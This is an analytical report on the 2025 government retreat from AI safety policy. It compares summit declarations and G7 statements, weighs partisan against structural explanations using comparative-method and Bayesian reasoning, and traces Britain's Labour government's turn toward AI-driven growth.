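# Party politics or structural pressure: what a comparison of governments shows about the 2025 retreat from AI safety

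## What was the retreat from AI safety, and how is it explained?

In the 2025 retreat from AI safety, governments said and did less to limit the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and more to promote its growth and use. The shift was most abrupt in the United States, where Donald Trump's Republican administration succeeded Joe Biden's Democratic one in January. Governments of other parties moved the same way at about the same time, including those of Britain, France, Japan and Canada, as did the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU). Some observers favor a partisan explanation, in which the retreat followed from which party held power, above all from the Republican return to the White House. Others favor a structural one, in which weak growth, competition between states and the power of the AI industry pushed governments of every party in the same direction.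 Observers also disagree about how far the retreat went.

### What governments were retreating from

"AI safety" is a loose term. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* uses it for the techniques, policies and guidelines that reduce the harm AI systems can do while securing their benefits. These harms range from hiring software that marks down women's CVs to engineered pathogens. A government can stop addressing harms at one end of that range while still addressing those at the other, which is one reason people looking at the same events disagree about what happened.

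The international summits that began in 2023 were mostly about severe risks, and therefore about "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, officially defines these as models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Models that met this definition in 2023 no longer do, because newer ones have surpassed them.

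Governments set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities and failures. Britain launched the first in November 2023, and ministers told the UK Parliament that it would build the public sector's own capacity for safety testing and research. The United States followed the same month. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France and Canada set up theirs later, according to the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit*, while the EU gave the job to its AI Office. The British and American institutes tested models by agreement with the companies and had no power to stop a release.

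That limit illustrates the difference between a voluntary commitment and a binding rule, which is a legal duty that someone can enforce. In May 2024 a group of leading developers promised to write and follow safety frameworks that would keep the risks of their frontier systems tolerable. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI among them. A company that broke the promise risked embarrassment. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, large developers must do something quite similar. They have to publish a framework, comply with it and report critical incidents. According to the German Marshall Fund, the penalty for failing to report is up to $1 million per violation.

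### Four summits and the G7

The swing is easiest to see in one series of documents that governments negotiated for the same purpose. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The signatories, who included both the United States and China, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or accidental, and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. They made non-binding promises of policies graded by risk, better ways of evaluating models and a network of safety research. They also considered growth, recognising the case for a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation.

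South Korea and Britain co-chaired the second summit six months later. In the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals" and backed the new safety institutes. China attended but did not sign. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how the AI elite talks, treats the addition of innovation to the agenda as a faint early sign of the retreat from safety.

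France hosted the third summit in February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. In the closing statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full, the signatories commended Bletchley and Seoul for advancing cooperation on safety, but they merely "note the voluntary commitments launched there". A commentary on eTrade for all points out that, in diplomatic usage, noting something stops just short of ignoring it. The only sentence about risks concerns "information integrity". The statement does not mention misuse of advanced systems or loss of control over them, both prominent at Bletchley. Peter Wildeford criticised this omission at the time in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*. The statement marked the sharpest break in the series, yet Trump's government refused to sign it, as did Britain.

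India's AI Impact Summit followed in February 2026. Its declaration, reproduced in full in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), consists largely of charters, playbooks and platforms described as voluntary. This time the United States signed. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) connects the signature to that wording, because the Trump administration rejects global governance of AI but may be open to non-binding cooperation.

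| Document | Date | Who endorsed it | "safe" or "safety" | "risk" or "risks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, UK and China | 15 | 17 |
| Seoul Declaration | May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU, including the US and UK but not China | 12 | 4 |
| Paris statement | February 2025 | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China but not the US or UK | 6 | 1 |
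| G7 statement on AI for Prosperity | June 2025 | G7 leaders | 1 | 1 |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency, including the US, UK and China | 0 | 0 |

The counts cover the main text of each document, excluding titles and lists of signatories, and include compounds such as "risk-based". The count for "safety" held up at Seoul, in a text about half as long as Bletchley's, and dropped at Paris. The count for "risk" had already fallen at Seoul in May 2024, when Biden was president and the Conservatives still governed Britain. In two of the four places where "risk" remained, the leaders mentioned it alongside "benefits".

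Others have also counted these words. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs, found neither "risk" nor "safety" in the Delhi declaration and read the summits as a gradual shift that Delhi completed. A table in the researcher Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* shows a larger drop. Its count of "safety" and "safe" falls from 82 at Bletchley to 38 at Seoul, 6 at Paris and 0 at Delhi, and its count of "risk" falls from 57 to 26, 1 and 0. The Paris figures match the Paris statement alone, but the Bletchley and Seoul figures are several times what those declarations contain. Abraham must therefore have pooled more documents for the earlier summits than for the later ones, which makes a real decline look steeper than it was.

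Word counts can also mislead because a drafter can swap one word for another without changing the substance. But in the Delhi text, the substance changed too. Its passage on "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI proposes "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that "enable innovation", and contains nothing on testing frontier models for dangerous abilities.

Summit agendas are also host-driven, according to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026). And a declaration that nearly ninety governments can accept will differ from one that eleven leaders negotiate, even if opinion has not changed in between. The G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, is a better check because its membership is fixed, although its presidency rotates and several of the leaders had changed. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 set up the Hiroshima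 AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In the code, the G7 asked developers to test for biological threats and even to look for models capable of "self-replicating".

Two years later, under Canada's presidency, the G7 (2025) issued its Leaders' Statement on AI for Prosperity. Jakub Kraus (2025) wrote in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, an article for the law and security site Lawfare, "The word 'safety' appears exactly zero times". "Safe" occurs once, in the title of a 2024 plan that the leaders cite, and "risks" occurs once, for the danger that developing countries will miss out on the technology. The leaders promised faster adoption of AI in government and small firms, and energy to run it. They did not disown the Hiroshima code, and they promised to publicise its reporting framework, but as a way of building customers'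 trust so that more businesses would buy AI.

Kraus also looks at earlier years, which complicate the idea that governments retreated from a settled position. G7 texts from 2016 to 2018 were largely enthusiastic about AI, with some attention to accountability and bias. Concern about severe risks peaked in 2023, after the chatbot ChatGPT had made the technology famous, and was still strong in 2024. The cautious period therefore lasted about two years, and 2025 looks partly like a return to the earlier enthusiasm.

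### The dispute over the word "retreat"

Some analysts think "retreat" overstates what happened, because government safety work continued while the rhetoric changed. The German Marshall Fund collects the American evidence. The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but directed it in the AI Action Plan to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks. Federal agencies still had to apply human oversight and risk management to "high-impact" uses of AI. The United States stayed in the international network of safety institutes, whose new name omits the word "safety". In May 2025 Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. California and New York adopted binding rules for frontier developers, and legislators of both parties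 introduced similar bills elsewhere.

There is comparable evidence abroad. Brookings titled part of its account of the Delhi summit "AI safety abides". Shortly before the summit, Britain released the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment of the capabilities and dangers of general-purpose AI. In a foreword, the British minister Kanishka Narayan wrote that a shared understanding of AI's capabilities would build trust and "enable adoption", which shows how the case for such work had changed.

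A different objection is that governments were right to change which risks they focused on. The philosopher John Tasioulas, in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment*, called the Paris summit a "welcome shift" from existential threats toward human rights, sustainability and the future of work. The commentary on eTrade for all agrees and adds market concentration to the list. The Paris text partly supports this view, since its signatories agreed to set up observatories on AI and jobs. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended the summit, writes in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that organisers had "excised" discussion of severe risk and that talk of present harms was also muted.

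Even Britain's refusal to sign the Paris declaration does not by itself show whether Britain was retreating from AI safety. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggests that Britain may have been defending the legacy of the Bletchley summit against a weak text. That fits the government's official reasons, which were that the declaration offered too little practical clarity on governance and too little on national security. Tasioulas saw alignment with the United States as part of the motive.

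Kraus acknowledges much of the evidence for continuity, including new state laws, joint testing by several institutes and Britain's first AI dialogue with China, but still judges such examples "increasingly the exception rather than the norm". That seems right about declarations and the stated aims of national governments, but less convincing about testing. *Position* (2026), a paper on whether anyone can verify AI companies' safety claims, distinguishes the growth in outside evaluation of models from the shift in public framing away from checking for catastrophic risk before release. The record on binding rules is mixed. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability and Britain kept postponing its AI bill in the same months that American states were legislating. "Retreat" is a fair name so long as it does not suggest that governments dismantled a body of enforceable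 law on frontier AI, since hardly any existed outside the EU.

### The two explanations at their strongest

In one article, Kraus argues both sides of the dispute over what caused the retreat. One part describes a "Trump effect", and the next starts from the premise that Trump "cannot singlehandedly explain" the change.

The partisan explanation rests mainly on how much the earlier safety effort depended on one administration. Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, said that the G7 code was "built heavily upon" promises that companies had first made to the Biden White House. The same administration introduced the first major UN General Assembly resolution on AI and opened talks on the subject with China. The change of party removed this sponsor and brought in people who had their own reasons to dislike the project. Some Republicans regarded "AI safety" as a polite name for left-wing social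 policy, and in April 2025 Senator Ted Cruz accused an AI policy group of promoting safety standards aligned with "Biden-era censorship". The new administration also distrusted multilateral agreements and saw foreign regulation of technology as an attack on American companies. The partisan explanation is plausible because a Democratic president would have faced the same China and the same AI industry without holding these views.

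The structural case starts with policy changes that Trump could not have caused. In late 2023 France, along with Germany and Italy, opposed binding rules for general-purpose models, though France itself had proposed regulating them about eighteen months earlier. It was also planning the Paris summit well before the American election. Kraus attributes the change to ChatGPT, which frightened governments but also persuaded investors and ministers that they could miss out on a fortune. By mid-2025 OpenAI reported more than $10 billion in annual recurring revenue, armies were using AI in Ukraine, and companies had the money and motive to lobby against rules. Kraus cites figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China 15 percent, so any other government could conclude that caution would leave it further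 behind.

People close to the summits describe the mood in similar terms. According to DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), Paris made competition the "North Star" of AI policy at a time when Washington and Brussels had new leaders and other leaders, including China's, were intent on growth at home. A participant in all four summits, interviewed by the Carnegie Endowment, linked the Paris pivot to a feeling, especially in Europe, that nobody wanted to be known only as a regulator for long. The structural explanation, in its strongest form, applies to Washington too. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the month of Trump's inauguration, and the American chipmaker Nvidia's share price then had a record fall, which would have alarmed any president.

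The structural explanation is weakest on timing. Rivalry with China, slow growth in Europe and corporate lobbying all existed in November 2023, when governments signed the Bletchley Declaration. The explanation therefore works only if these pressures intensified between then and 2025. Kraus's evidence on revenue, military use and DeepSeek suggests that they did, though it does not measure by how much. The two explanations also overlap. Kraus includes competition with China in the Trump effect, as a reason for the administration's hostility to rules, and lists geopolitical competition again among the deeper causes.

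### Three versions of the partisan claim

"Party explains it" can mean at least three things, and evidence that sinks one of them may leave the others afloat.

The narrowest version is that a change of party explains the turn in one country, the United States. What Britain or Japan did cannot directly refute this. If other governments turned under the same pressures, it is more likely that the United States would also have turned under a Democratic president, but how Republicans and Democrats vote and legislate on AI under the same conditions is better evidence.

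A broader version of this explanation is that right-of-centre governments deregulate wherever they govern. Britain does not fit this pattern, although one country does not refute a general tendency. A Conservative government convened the Bletchley summit and co-chaired the one in Seoul, and the Labour government that followed removed the word "safety" from the British institute's name.

US transmission is the possibility that a partisan turn in Washington caused the turns elsewhere, through threats, incentives or example. Kraus thinks leaders who wanted to calm relations with Trump may have hesitated to press for AI policies he disliked. In February 2025, Trump had ordered plans for tariffs against countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a Times report that the United States demanded a Paris statement with no reference to existential risk, the environmental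 impact of AI or the United Nations. If the report is right, the United States got only part of what it wanted, because the published text does not mention existential risk but cites the UN repeatedly and mentions the environment.

This version is the hardest to separate from the structural explanation, because both predict that many governments of different parties will change course at about the same time. Within roughly a week in February 2025, Britain renamed its institute, the EU said it would drop the liability rules, and news emerged of deep cuts at the American institute. Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns*, written at the time, left open whether the Europeans were following Trump. A government that changed course before November 2024 is very unlikely to have been following him. For one that changed course afterwards, the date is weak evidence for either explanation,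 and deciding between them requires evidence of why its ministers acted.

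## How can comparing governments test the two explanations?

Nobody can observe what would have happened if a Democrat had entered the White House in January 2025. The closest substitute is to compare governments that differed in party, or in the pressures they faced, and see which of them turned away from AI safety. Comparing only a handful of governments can settle one part of the dispute quite firmly, but another part stays open however many governments turned, for reasons that philosophers and political scientists worked out long before AI policy existed.

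### Agreement and difference

The basic procedures come from the philosopher John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* (1843). In the method of agreement, an investigator takes several cases with the same outcome and looks for the one circumstance they have in common. In the method of difference, the investigator compares a case that has the outcome with one that doesn't but matches it in every respect but one. That difference is then the cause, or an indispensable part of it.

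The method of agreement starts with the governments that retreated from AI safety, which were Republican in Washington, Labour in London and Liberal in Ottawa. They belong to different parties, so a shared party cannot explain the retreat. But all three had watched the same boom in AI investment, worried about foreign competition and, from January 2025, operated in a world where Trump was president. The method cannot rule out any of these shared conditions as an explanation.

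It also has a deeper flaw, which is that the same outcome can have different causes in different places. Mill called this plurality of causes. Republican ideology might have caused the retreat in Washington and weak growth the one in London, in which case nothing the two governments share need have caused either. Extra cases help only if they vary. Mill thought that cases repeating a familiar combination add nothing, and that a single case without one of the suspected causes is worth more than many of them. By that standard, we would learn a lot from a fourth center-left government that retreated in the spring of 2024, but very little from one that retreated in the spring of 2025.

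The method of difference does not have this flaw, but Mill believed that nations could never satisfy its conditions. His example was that testing whether tariffs make a country rich would require two nations alike in everything except their trade policy. Two such nations would have the same trade policy too, because the causes of that policy would be the same in both. Parties raise the same problem. Voters may elect a deregulating party because they are worried about growth, in which case the party and the economic pressure occur together and a comparison cannot easily separate their effects.

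### Few governments, many variables

In *Comparative Politics and the Comparative Method*, the political scientist Arend Lijphart (1971) called Mill's standard too strict but agreed that researchers should get as close to it as they can. He described the difficulty as "many variables, small number of cases". The same difficulty arises here, because the retreat has at least five possible causes: the party in power, weak growth, competition between states, industry power and pressure from Washington. If each is simply present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations. The United States, Britain, France, the European Commission, Japan and Canada can cover at most six of them. Some of the 32 cannot be observed at all, because Trump's victory was part of the background for every government in 2025.

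One of Lijphart's remedies is to add cases, including historical ones. Another is to choose "comparable" cases, which are alike in the many respects a researcher wants to hold constant but differ in the few under study. Researchers can often find the best comparable cases within a single country. Lijphart borrows an example from the anthropologist Raoul Naroll, who advised testing theories about cabinet and presidential government by comparing Manitoba with North Dakota rather than Britain with the United States.

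American states are also useful to compare because they share a national economy, a set of AI companies and a rivalry with China, but differ in which party governs. Comparing votes within one legislature holds even more constant. But state legislators do not have to manage that rivalry, so their votes are better evidence about the effect of party than about how a president of either party would respond to foreign competition.

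Lijphart also recommends comparing one country with itself at different times, but cautions that a country is never quite the same at two dates. The United States before and after January 2025 is a poor case, because the shock of DeepSeek's R1 model came just as the party in power changed. Britain is a better one, because power passed from the right to the left, so a right-wing preference for deregulation cannot explain any later retreat from AI safety.

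Adam Przeworski and Henry Teune gave these strategies their usual names in 1970. In a most-similar-systems design, as Oxford University Press' *Small n-Methods* defines it, researchers compare very similar systems to explain a difference between them. In a most-different-systems design, they compare very different systems to explain a similarity. Two states with similar economies but different ruling parties and different AI laws would suit the first design. France, Japan and Canada, which all turned within a year or two of each other, would suit the second. Any factor that differs among the three cannot be necessary for a turn.

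Przeworski and Teune preferred the second design because two countries that seem very similar usually differ in more than one way. Frendreis (1983) argued in *Explanation of Variation and Detection of Covariation* that the two designs have the same logical structure and that neither is superior. For studying the retreat, the choice is mostly practical. Comparing very different countries can show whether structural pressures have an effect without Republicans in power, and comparing very similar states can show whether party matters when the pressures are equal.

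### What a turn under another party proves

A cause is necessary for an outcome if the outcome never occurs without it, and sufficient if the outcome always follows it. If even one Labour or Liberal government clearly turned away from AI safety, then neither Republican rule nor conservative rule generally is necessary for such a turn. Necessity is the part of the dispute that a few cases can settle.

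"A Republican victory was not necessary" could also mean that Britain and Canada would have turned away from AI safety even if Trump had lost in November 2024. Their turns alone cannot show that, because the change in the US may have influenced them. This stronger claim depends on when each government turned and on ministers' reasons for turning.

Turns away from AI safety in other countries also do not show that party politics had no effect in the United States. People who have never smoked can get lung cancer, but that does not mean smoking did no harm to the smokers who got it. Mill made the same point about politics. If an outcome appears where a suspected cause is absent, an investigator may conclude that "the effect is sometimes produced without it", but not that the cause has no effect where it is present.

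That leaves four possibilities for Washington. Republican views alone may have produced the turn, or the pressures alone may have. Both may have been present, with either one enough to produce it, or the turn may have needed both. Distinguishing these is useful because the claim that "party mattered" fits three of the four and is therefore very hard to refute. *Understanding Bayesianism*, a defense of using probability theory in case studies, addresses this problem of hypotheses that do not exclude one another.

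Other governments' retreats from AI safety make it more likely that structural pressures alone would have caused the American retreat. This is not certain, because the United States has most of the world's AI computing power, and the leader in a race may react differently from the countries behind it. If the pressures would have been enough, a Democratic administration would also have retreated, whether or not Republican views would have been enough on their own. Comparing the United States with other countries cannot show whether those views would have been enough.

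Party might also explain how far the United States retreated from AI safety rather than whether it did. A researcher could attribute the typical retreat under other parties to shared pressures and the rest of the American retreat to the Republicans. Mill called this kind of subtraction the method of residues. He objected that an investigator can subtract the effects of several causes but never of all causes except one. The rest of the American retreat might be due to the size of the country's AI industry, for instance.

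The opposite error is to dismiss the partisan explanation because one country, such as Britain, does not fit it. Lijphart warned against rejecting a tendency over a single deviant case and admitted that he had once done so. He had disputed a theory linking large numbers of parties to political instability by pointing to the Netherlands between the world wars, which had six parties and was stable. Deviant cases weaken a claim about a tendency, but they refute it only when there are enough of them to make the relationship disappear.

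### When five turns count as one

In the late 1880s the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of customs across many societies. Francis Galton asked how many of the societies had arrived at their customs independently, since any that had copied a common source would be "duplicates of the same original". Political scientists still call this Galton's problem. Gilardi (2012), in *Interdependence*, quotes Przeworski and Teune as saying that if similarity within a group results from diffusion, "there is only one independent observation".

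Governments' AI policies are especially hard to treat as independent cases. When the G7 leaders sign a statement that omits the word "safety", that is one event, not seven. France influences the European Commission and must follow its rules. Gilardi points out that governments can also adopt similar policies without influencing each other, because they face similar problems. Similar policies alone therefore do not show whether governments copied one another, obeyed the same ally or reacted separately to the same pressure.

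Suppose that exactly one of the two explanations is true. If it is the structural one, a government that is not conservative has a 0.7 probability of retreating from AI safety. If it is the partisan one, the probability is 0.2, because governments sometimes change course for reasons of their own. These numbers are invented, as nobody has measured the real probabilities. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, observing one such retreat multiplies the odds in favor of the structural explanation by 0.7 ÷ 0.2, or 3.5. Someone who began with even odds would now be about 78 percent confident in it.

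If five governments turn independently, the factor applies five times. This multiplies the odds by 3.5 to the fifth power, about 525, and the same person becomes 99.8 percent confident. But if one common cause moved all five, so that the other four were bound to follow once the first turned, those four add no evidence and the factor for the whole group is still about 3.5.

Real cases will lie between these extremes, but closer to the pessimistic end than most people would guess. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a single common cause moved all five governments. The probability that all five turned is then 0.9 × 0.7⁵ + 0.1 × 0.7, or about 0.221, under the structural explanation, and 0.9 × 0.2⁵ + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 0.020, under the partisan one. The ratio is about 11, far below the 525 for governments that decide independently.

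| Governments that turned, with none holding out | Factor if all acted independently | Factor with a 10% chance of one common cause | Factor if one common cause is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 9 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 43 | 14 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 525 | 11 | 3.5 |
| 10 | about 276,000 | 5 | 3.5 |

In the third column, the evidence gets weaker after the third government because ten independent governments would rarely all turn. When all ten do, a common cause becomes the more likely explanation. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) proved the same effect for witnesses who pick a suspect from a police line-up. The analysis allowed for a small chance that the police had run the line-up badly and steered every witness to the same person. Even when only one line-up in ten thousand had this fault, ten witnesses who agreed were weaker evidence of guilt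 than three. When one line-up in a hundred had it and the probability of guilt started at 50 percent, no number of unanimous witnesses could raise that probability to 95 percent. Gunn and colleagues find a precedent in ancient Jewish law, under which a court that unanimously condemned a defendant had to acquit.

The example favors the structural explanation by assuming that a common cause, if there was one, was three and a half times as likely under that explanation as under its rival. If the common cause was Trump's pressure on other governments, the partisan explanation, extended to include US influence on other governments, would predict the five turns just as well, and the factor would be 1. Identifying what the five turns have in common therefore matters more than finding a sixth turn.

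These numbers are invented, and Fairfield and Charman (2017) concede in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* that nobody can specify such probabilities unambiguously. But they think assigning them helps to locate what people disagree about. It helps here, because two people could accept every fact about Britain, France, Japan and Canada and still reach very different conclusions if one regards the turns as separate decisions and the other does not.

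Competition between states makes it impossible for their decisions to be fully independent. If one government relaxes its rules to attract AI companies, it increases the pressure on the next, so part of the structural explanation is that governments influence one another. Jahn (2006), in *Globalization as ‘Galton's Problem’*, similarly argued about welfare states that globalization is a form of diffusion, and that most studies of its effects on national policy do not take enough account of this. According to Braun and Gilardi (2006), researchers long treated such influence as an annoyance and only later began to study it for its own sake. A comparison of governments in the 2025 retreat needs to study it directly, because half the dispute is over whether Washington moved the others.

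### Four measures of a turn

Comparing governments requires a definition of a turn, and the dispute over the word "retreat" shows how much people can disagree about one. It helps to keep four measures separate.

Rhetoric is what governments say in speeches, strategies and declarations. It is easy to date and count, but governments can easily change it and it varies with the audience. Institutions and budgets are stronger evidence because they show what a government orders its AI safety institute to do and how many people and how much money it provides. Renaming an institute means little if its testing continues. But budgets lag behind decisions, often by a year.

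For voluntary commitments, the test is whether a government still asks companies for safety promises and checks whether they keep them. This is the hardest measure to use because governments rarely announce that they have lost interest in a promise. Binding rules are the most difficult to change, and they leave the clearest records when governments pass, delay, weaken or withdraw them. They are also slow, so a law that takes effect in 2025 may reflect the politics of 2023.

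Each measure should compare a government's position with its own earlier one. Otherwise, a government that started with strict rules and loosened them will look more committed to safety than one that started with few rules and kept them. New spending on data centers alone does not count as a retreat from safety, because a government can promote AI without doing less about its risks.

The four measures should be kept separate. Lijphart recommends merging variables when they express much the same underlying characteristic, but these do not. Declarations moved much further than testing did, and an average would conceal that. The measures may also respond to different causes. A government that wanted to placate Washington with little effort would probably start with its declarations, while companies that lobby against regulation care most about binding rules. Researchers should settle on the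 measures before looking at the countries, because with four available they can nearly always find one on which a given government changed course and another on which it did not.

### What each explanation predicts

The table separates US transmission from the narrower claim that a government's own party decides its policy, because the two predict different things.

| | The government's own party | US transmission | Structural explanation |
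|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Turns follow a change of party in the same country | Turns follow Trump's election in November 2024, or a particular threat or offer | Turns follow a rise in the pressures, and some come before November 2024 |
| Party | Right-of-center governments turn more often and further | Governments of any party turn | Governments of any party turn |
| Exposure to pressure | Matters little among governments of the same party | Those most dependent on the United States turn furthest | Those with the weakest growth, the most at stake in the AI race or the strongest AI industry lobby turn furthest |
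| Later reversal | Needs another change of party | Follows a change in Washington's position | Follows a change in the pressures, under the same party |

US transmission and the structural explanation look alike in the row on party, but timing can separate them if the dates are good enough. Comparing countries' exposure can also help, at least in principle. This uses Mill's method of concomitant variations, which checks whether more of the cause goes with more of the effect. Mill doubted that the method would work in politics, because so many causes contribute to each outcome that it need not rise and fall with any one of them. The comparison is also difficult in practice because a country that sells much of its output to the United States is exposed to both American threats and American competition, so the same governments will often have both kinds of dependence.

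Where comparing governments doesn't settle the question, the remaining option is process tracing, which tests a causal claim inside a single case using dates, documents and testimony about why officials took a decision. A cabinet paper from before the American election that recommended a weaker AI bill because of lost investment would be stronger evidence for structural pressure than adding several countries to the comparison. Evidence for party politics would be equally strong if a record showed ministers dropping the bill after a call from Washington.

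If governments return to safety without changing party, as in the last row, that counts against the idea that a government's own party determines its safety policy. It supports the structural explanation only if the pressures changed first. A government that restored its safety policies while growth was still weak, competition still fierce and the industry still powerful would fit neither explanation well, and would suggest that something else, such as public alarm, also affects policy.

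### Governments that did not turn

Lists of cases usually begin with Britain, France, Japan and Canada because these governments retreated from AI safety. Choosing cases by their outcome can distort the conclusions. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) tested the arguments of three admired studies in comparative politics on cases selected without regard to the outcome, and the conclusions changed in all three.

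Looking only at governments that turned can greatly overstate the evidence for the structural explanation. Suppose five governments turned and five others, also not conservative and under the same pressures, did not. On the earlier numbers, the probability that such a government holds firm is 0.3 under the structural explanation and 0.8 under the partisan one, so each one that holds firm multiplies the odds in favor of the structural explanation by 0.375. If all ten acted independently, the combined factor is about 3.9, whereas a researcher who looked only at the five that turned would have reported 525.

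Studying only governments that retreated from AI safety weakens some conclusions more than others. One Labour government that retreated is enough to refute the claim that only conservative governments do, however the case was found. But the claim that structural pressures are enough to make a government of any party retreat covers every government under those pressures. Only a government that faced them and didn't retreat could refute it, and a list of retreats leaves those governments out.

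Picking governments at random would not solve this. Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, warn that random choice creates serious problems when the sample is very small. If ten out of twenty governments had turned, a random sample of five would have about a 30 percent chance of including at least four that had turned or at least four that had not. Deliberate choice is better if it is based on exposure to the pressures and not on the outcome. Researchers will still argue about which governments belong in the comparison. *Insights and Pitfalls*, a later article on selection bias, says that disputes over the proper frame of comparison, and over what exactly the outcome is, can bog down the discussion.

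The missing cases include California and New York, which adopted binding rules for frontier developers while under many of the same pressures as Washington. Republican states belong in the comparison too, whether or not they legislated. The governments that retreated in 2025 can also serve as their own negative cases, since they signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, when many of the same pressures were already in place.

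## Why did Britain's Labour government turn to growth?

In Britain, power passed from right to left, the reverse of the change in America. Rishi Sunak's Conservatives hosted the Bletchley summit in 2023 and set up the first AI safety institute. Keir Starmer's Labour Party beat them in July 2024 after promising to go further, with binding rules. By the end of 2025, Labour had made growth the main purpose of its AI policy and renamed the institute, but still had not introduced the promised law. A right-wing preference for deregulation cannot explain this shift. Donald Trump's election might explain part of it, and the timing helps show which part.

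### A growth program with one safety law in it

The Conservatives had worried about frontier AI without regulating it. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, Sunak said that nobody should rely on developers "marking their own homework", but that Britain would not "rush to regulate". Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, mocked him as an "inaction man" and called for binding requirements. *From Turing to Tomorrow* reports that by February 2024 Sunak's government accepted that every country would eventually want mandatory rules for the most capable systems, but thought existing regulators could cope for now.

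The Labour Party's *Change* (2024), the manifesto on which Starmer won, promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The promise appears in the chapter on economic growth, under the heading "Driving innovation". On the same page, Labour also promised to support the AI industry, remove planning barriers to data centers and create a Regulatory Innovation Office to speed up approvals. In *Manifesto Review*, a comparison of the parties' AI proposals, Gent (2024) found it unclear how Labour meant the regulation to work.

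Labour therefore came to office with a growth program that included one safety law. Over the next eighteen months it pressed ahead with the rest of the program but not the law, and this difference needs explaining.

### Before the American election

The law was delayed almost at once. Many people expected an AI bill in the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, in which the monarch reads out the government's legislative plans. GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer* reports that the government pulled it at the last minute and did not disclose why. The UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024) gives the name of a bill in brackets after most proposals. The sentence on AI names no bill and commits ministers only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024), a research body that studies AI's effects on society, welcomed even this, but urged the government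 to keep up momentum.

Nine days later Kyle, now technology secretary, said in a written statement, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (UK Parliament, 2024), that he had asked Matt Clifford to write a plan for building up the AI industry and spreading the technology through the economy. Clifford was a technology entrepreneur who had organized the Bletchley summit for Sunak. Kyle cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could eventually raise British productivity by up to 1.5 percent a year. In the same statement he promised to legislate on frontier AI, give the institute a permanent legal basis, and open a consultation on both "shortly".

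Clifford's brief, the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Opportunities Action Plan terms of reference*, listed "regulatory reforms", data and infrastructure among the "enablers" of adoption. Rachel Reeves, the finance minister, explained the priority in the UK government's *AI expert to lead Action Plan to ensure UK reaps the benefits*, saying that growth was the government's "number one mission" and that AI could raise productivity.

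For a few months, though, the government cut back on AI as much as it promoted it. At the start of August it shelved £1.3 billion that the Conservatives had promised for computing, including £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. The department said its predecessors had never budgeted for the money (Alliance News, *UK government cuts GBP1.3 billion of UK tech and AI funding*, 2024). *UK Government Scraps £1.3bn Earmarked for AI and Tech Innovation* (Jackson, 2024) reported that Labour was also narrowing the planned AI bill.

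At the end of August the Reuters journalist Martin Coulter described a new, cost-cutting AI strategy that favored using AI in public services over direct investment in industry. Kyle had dismissed a senior policy adviser, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had co-founded the safety institute, and the government was thinking of scrapping the institute's planned office in San Francisco. A source close to the department said that Labour always needed to look different from the Conservatives, and that "reining in the AI safety stuff" was an easy way to do so.

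That remark from 2024 describes a party motive that the partisan explanation does not allow for. On the usual account, a right-of-center party drops safety because it dislikes regulation. If the source was right, Labour, a center-left party, had a reason to lose interest in safety because a Conservative prime minister had made it his cause. The change of party would then have mattered in Britain, but in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicts. However, this is a single anonymous remark, and Labour had just hired Sunak's own summit organizer, which seems inconsistent with wanting to look different from him.

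*The UK's AI Policy Pivot*, published on 6 September 2024 by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank in Washington, also blamed the change of government. It went beyond the evidence in one place, treating British support for the San Francisco office as finished when Coulter had reported only that ministers were considering ending it. That autumn the UK government was preparing a conference in San Francisco, where developers would discuss how to strengthen the safety plans they had promised at Seoul.

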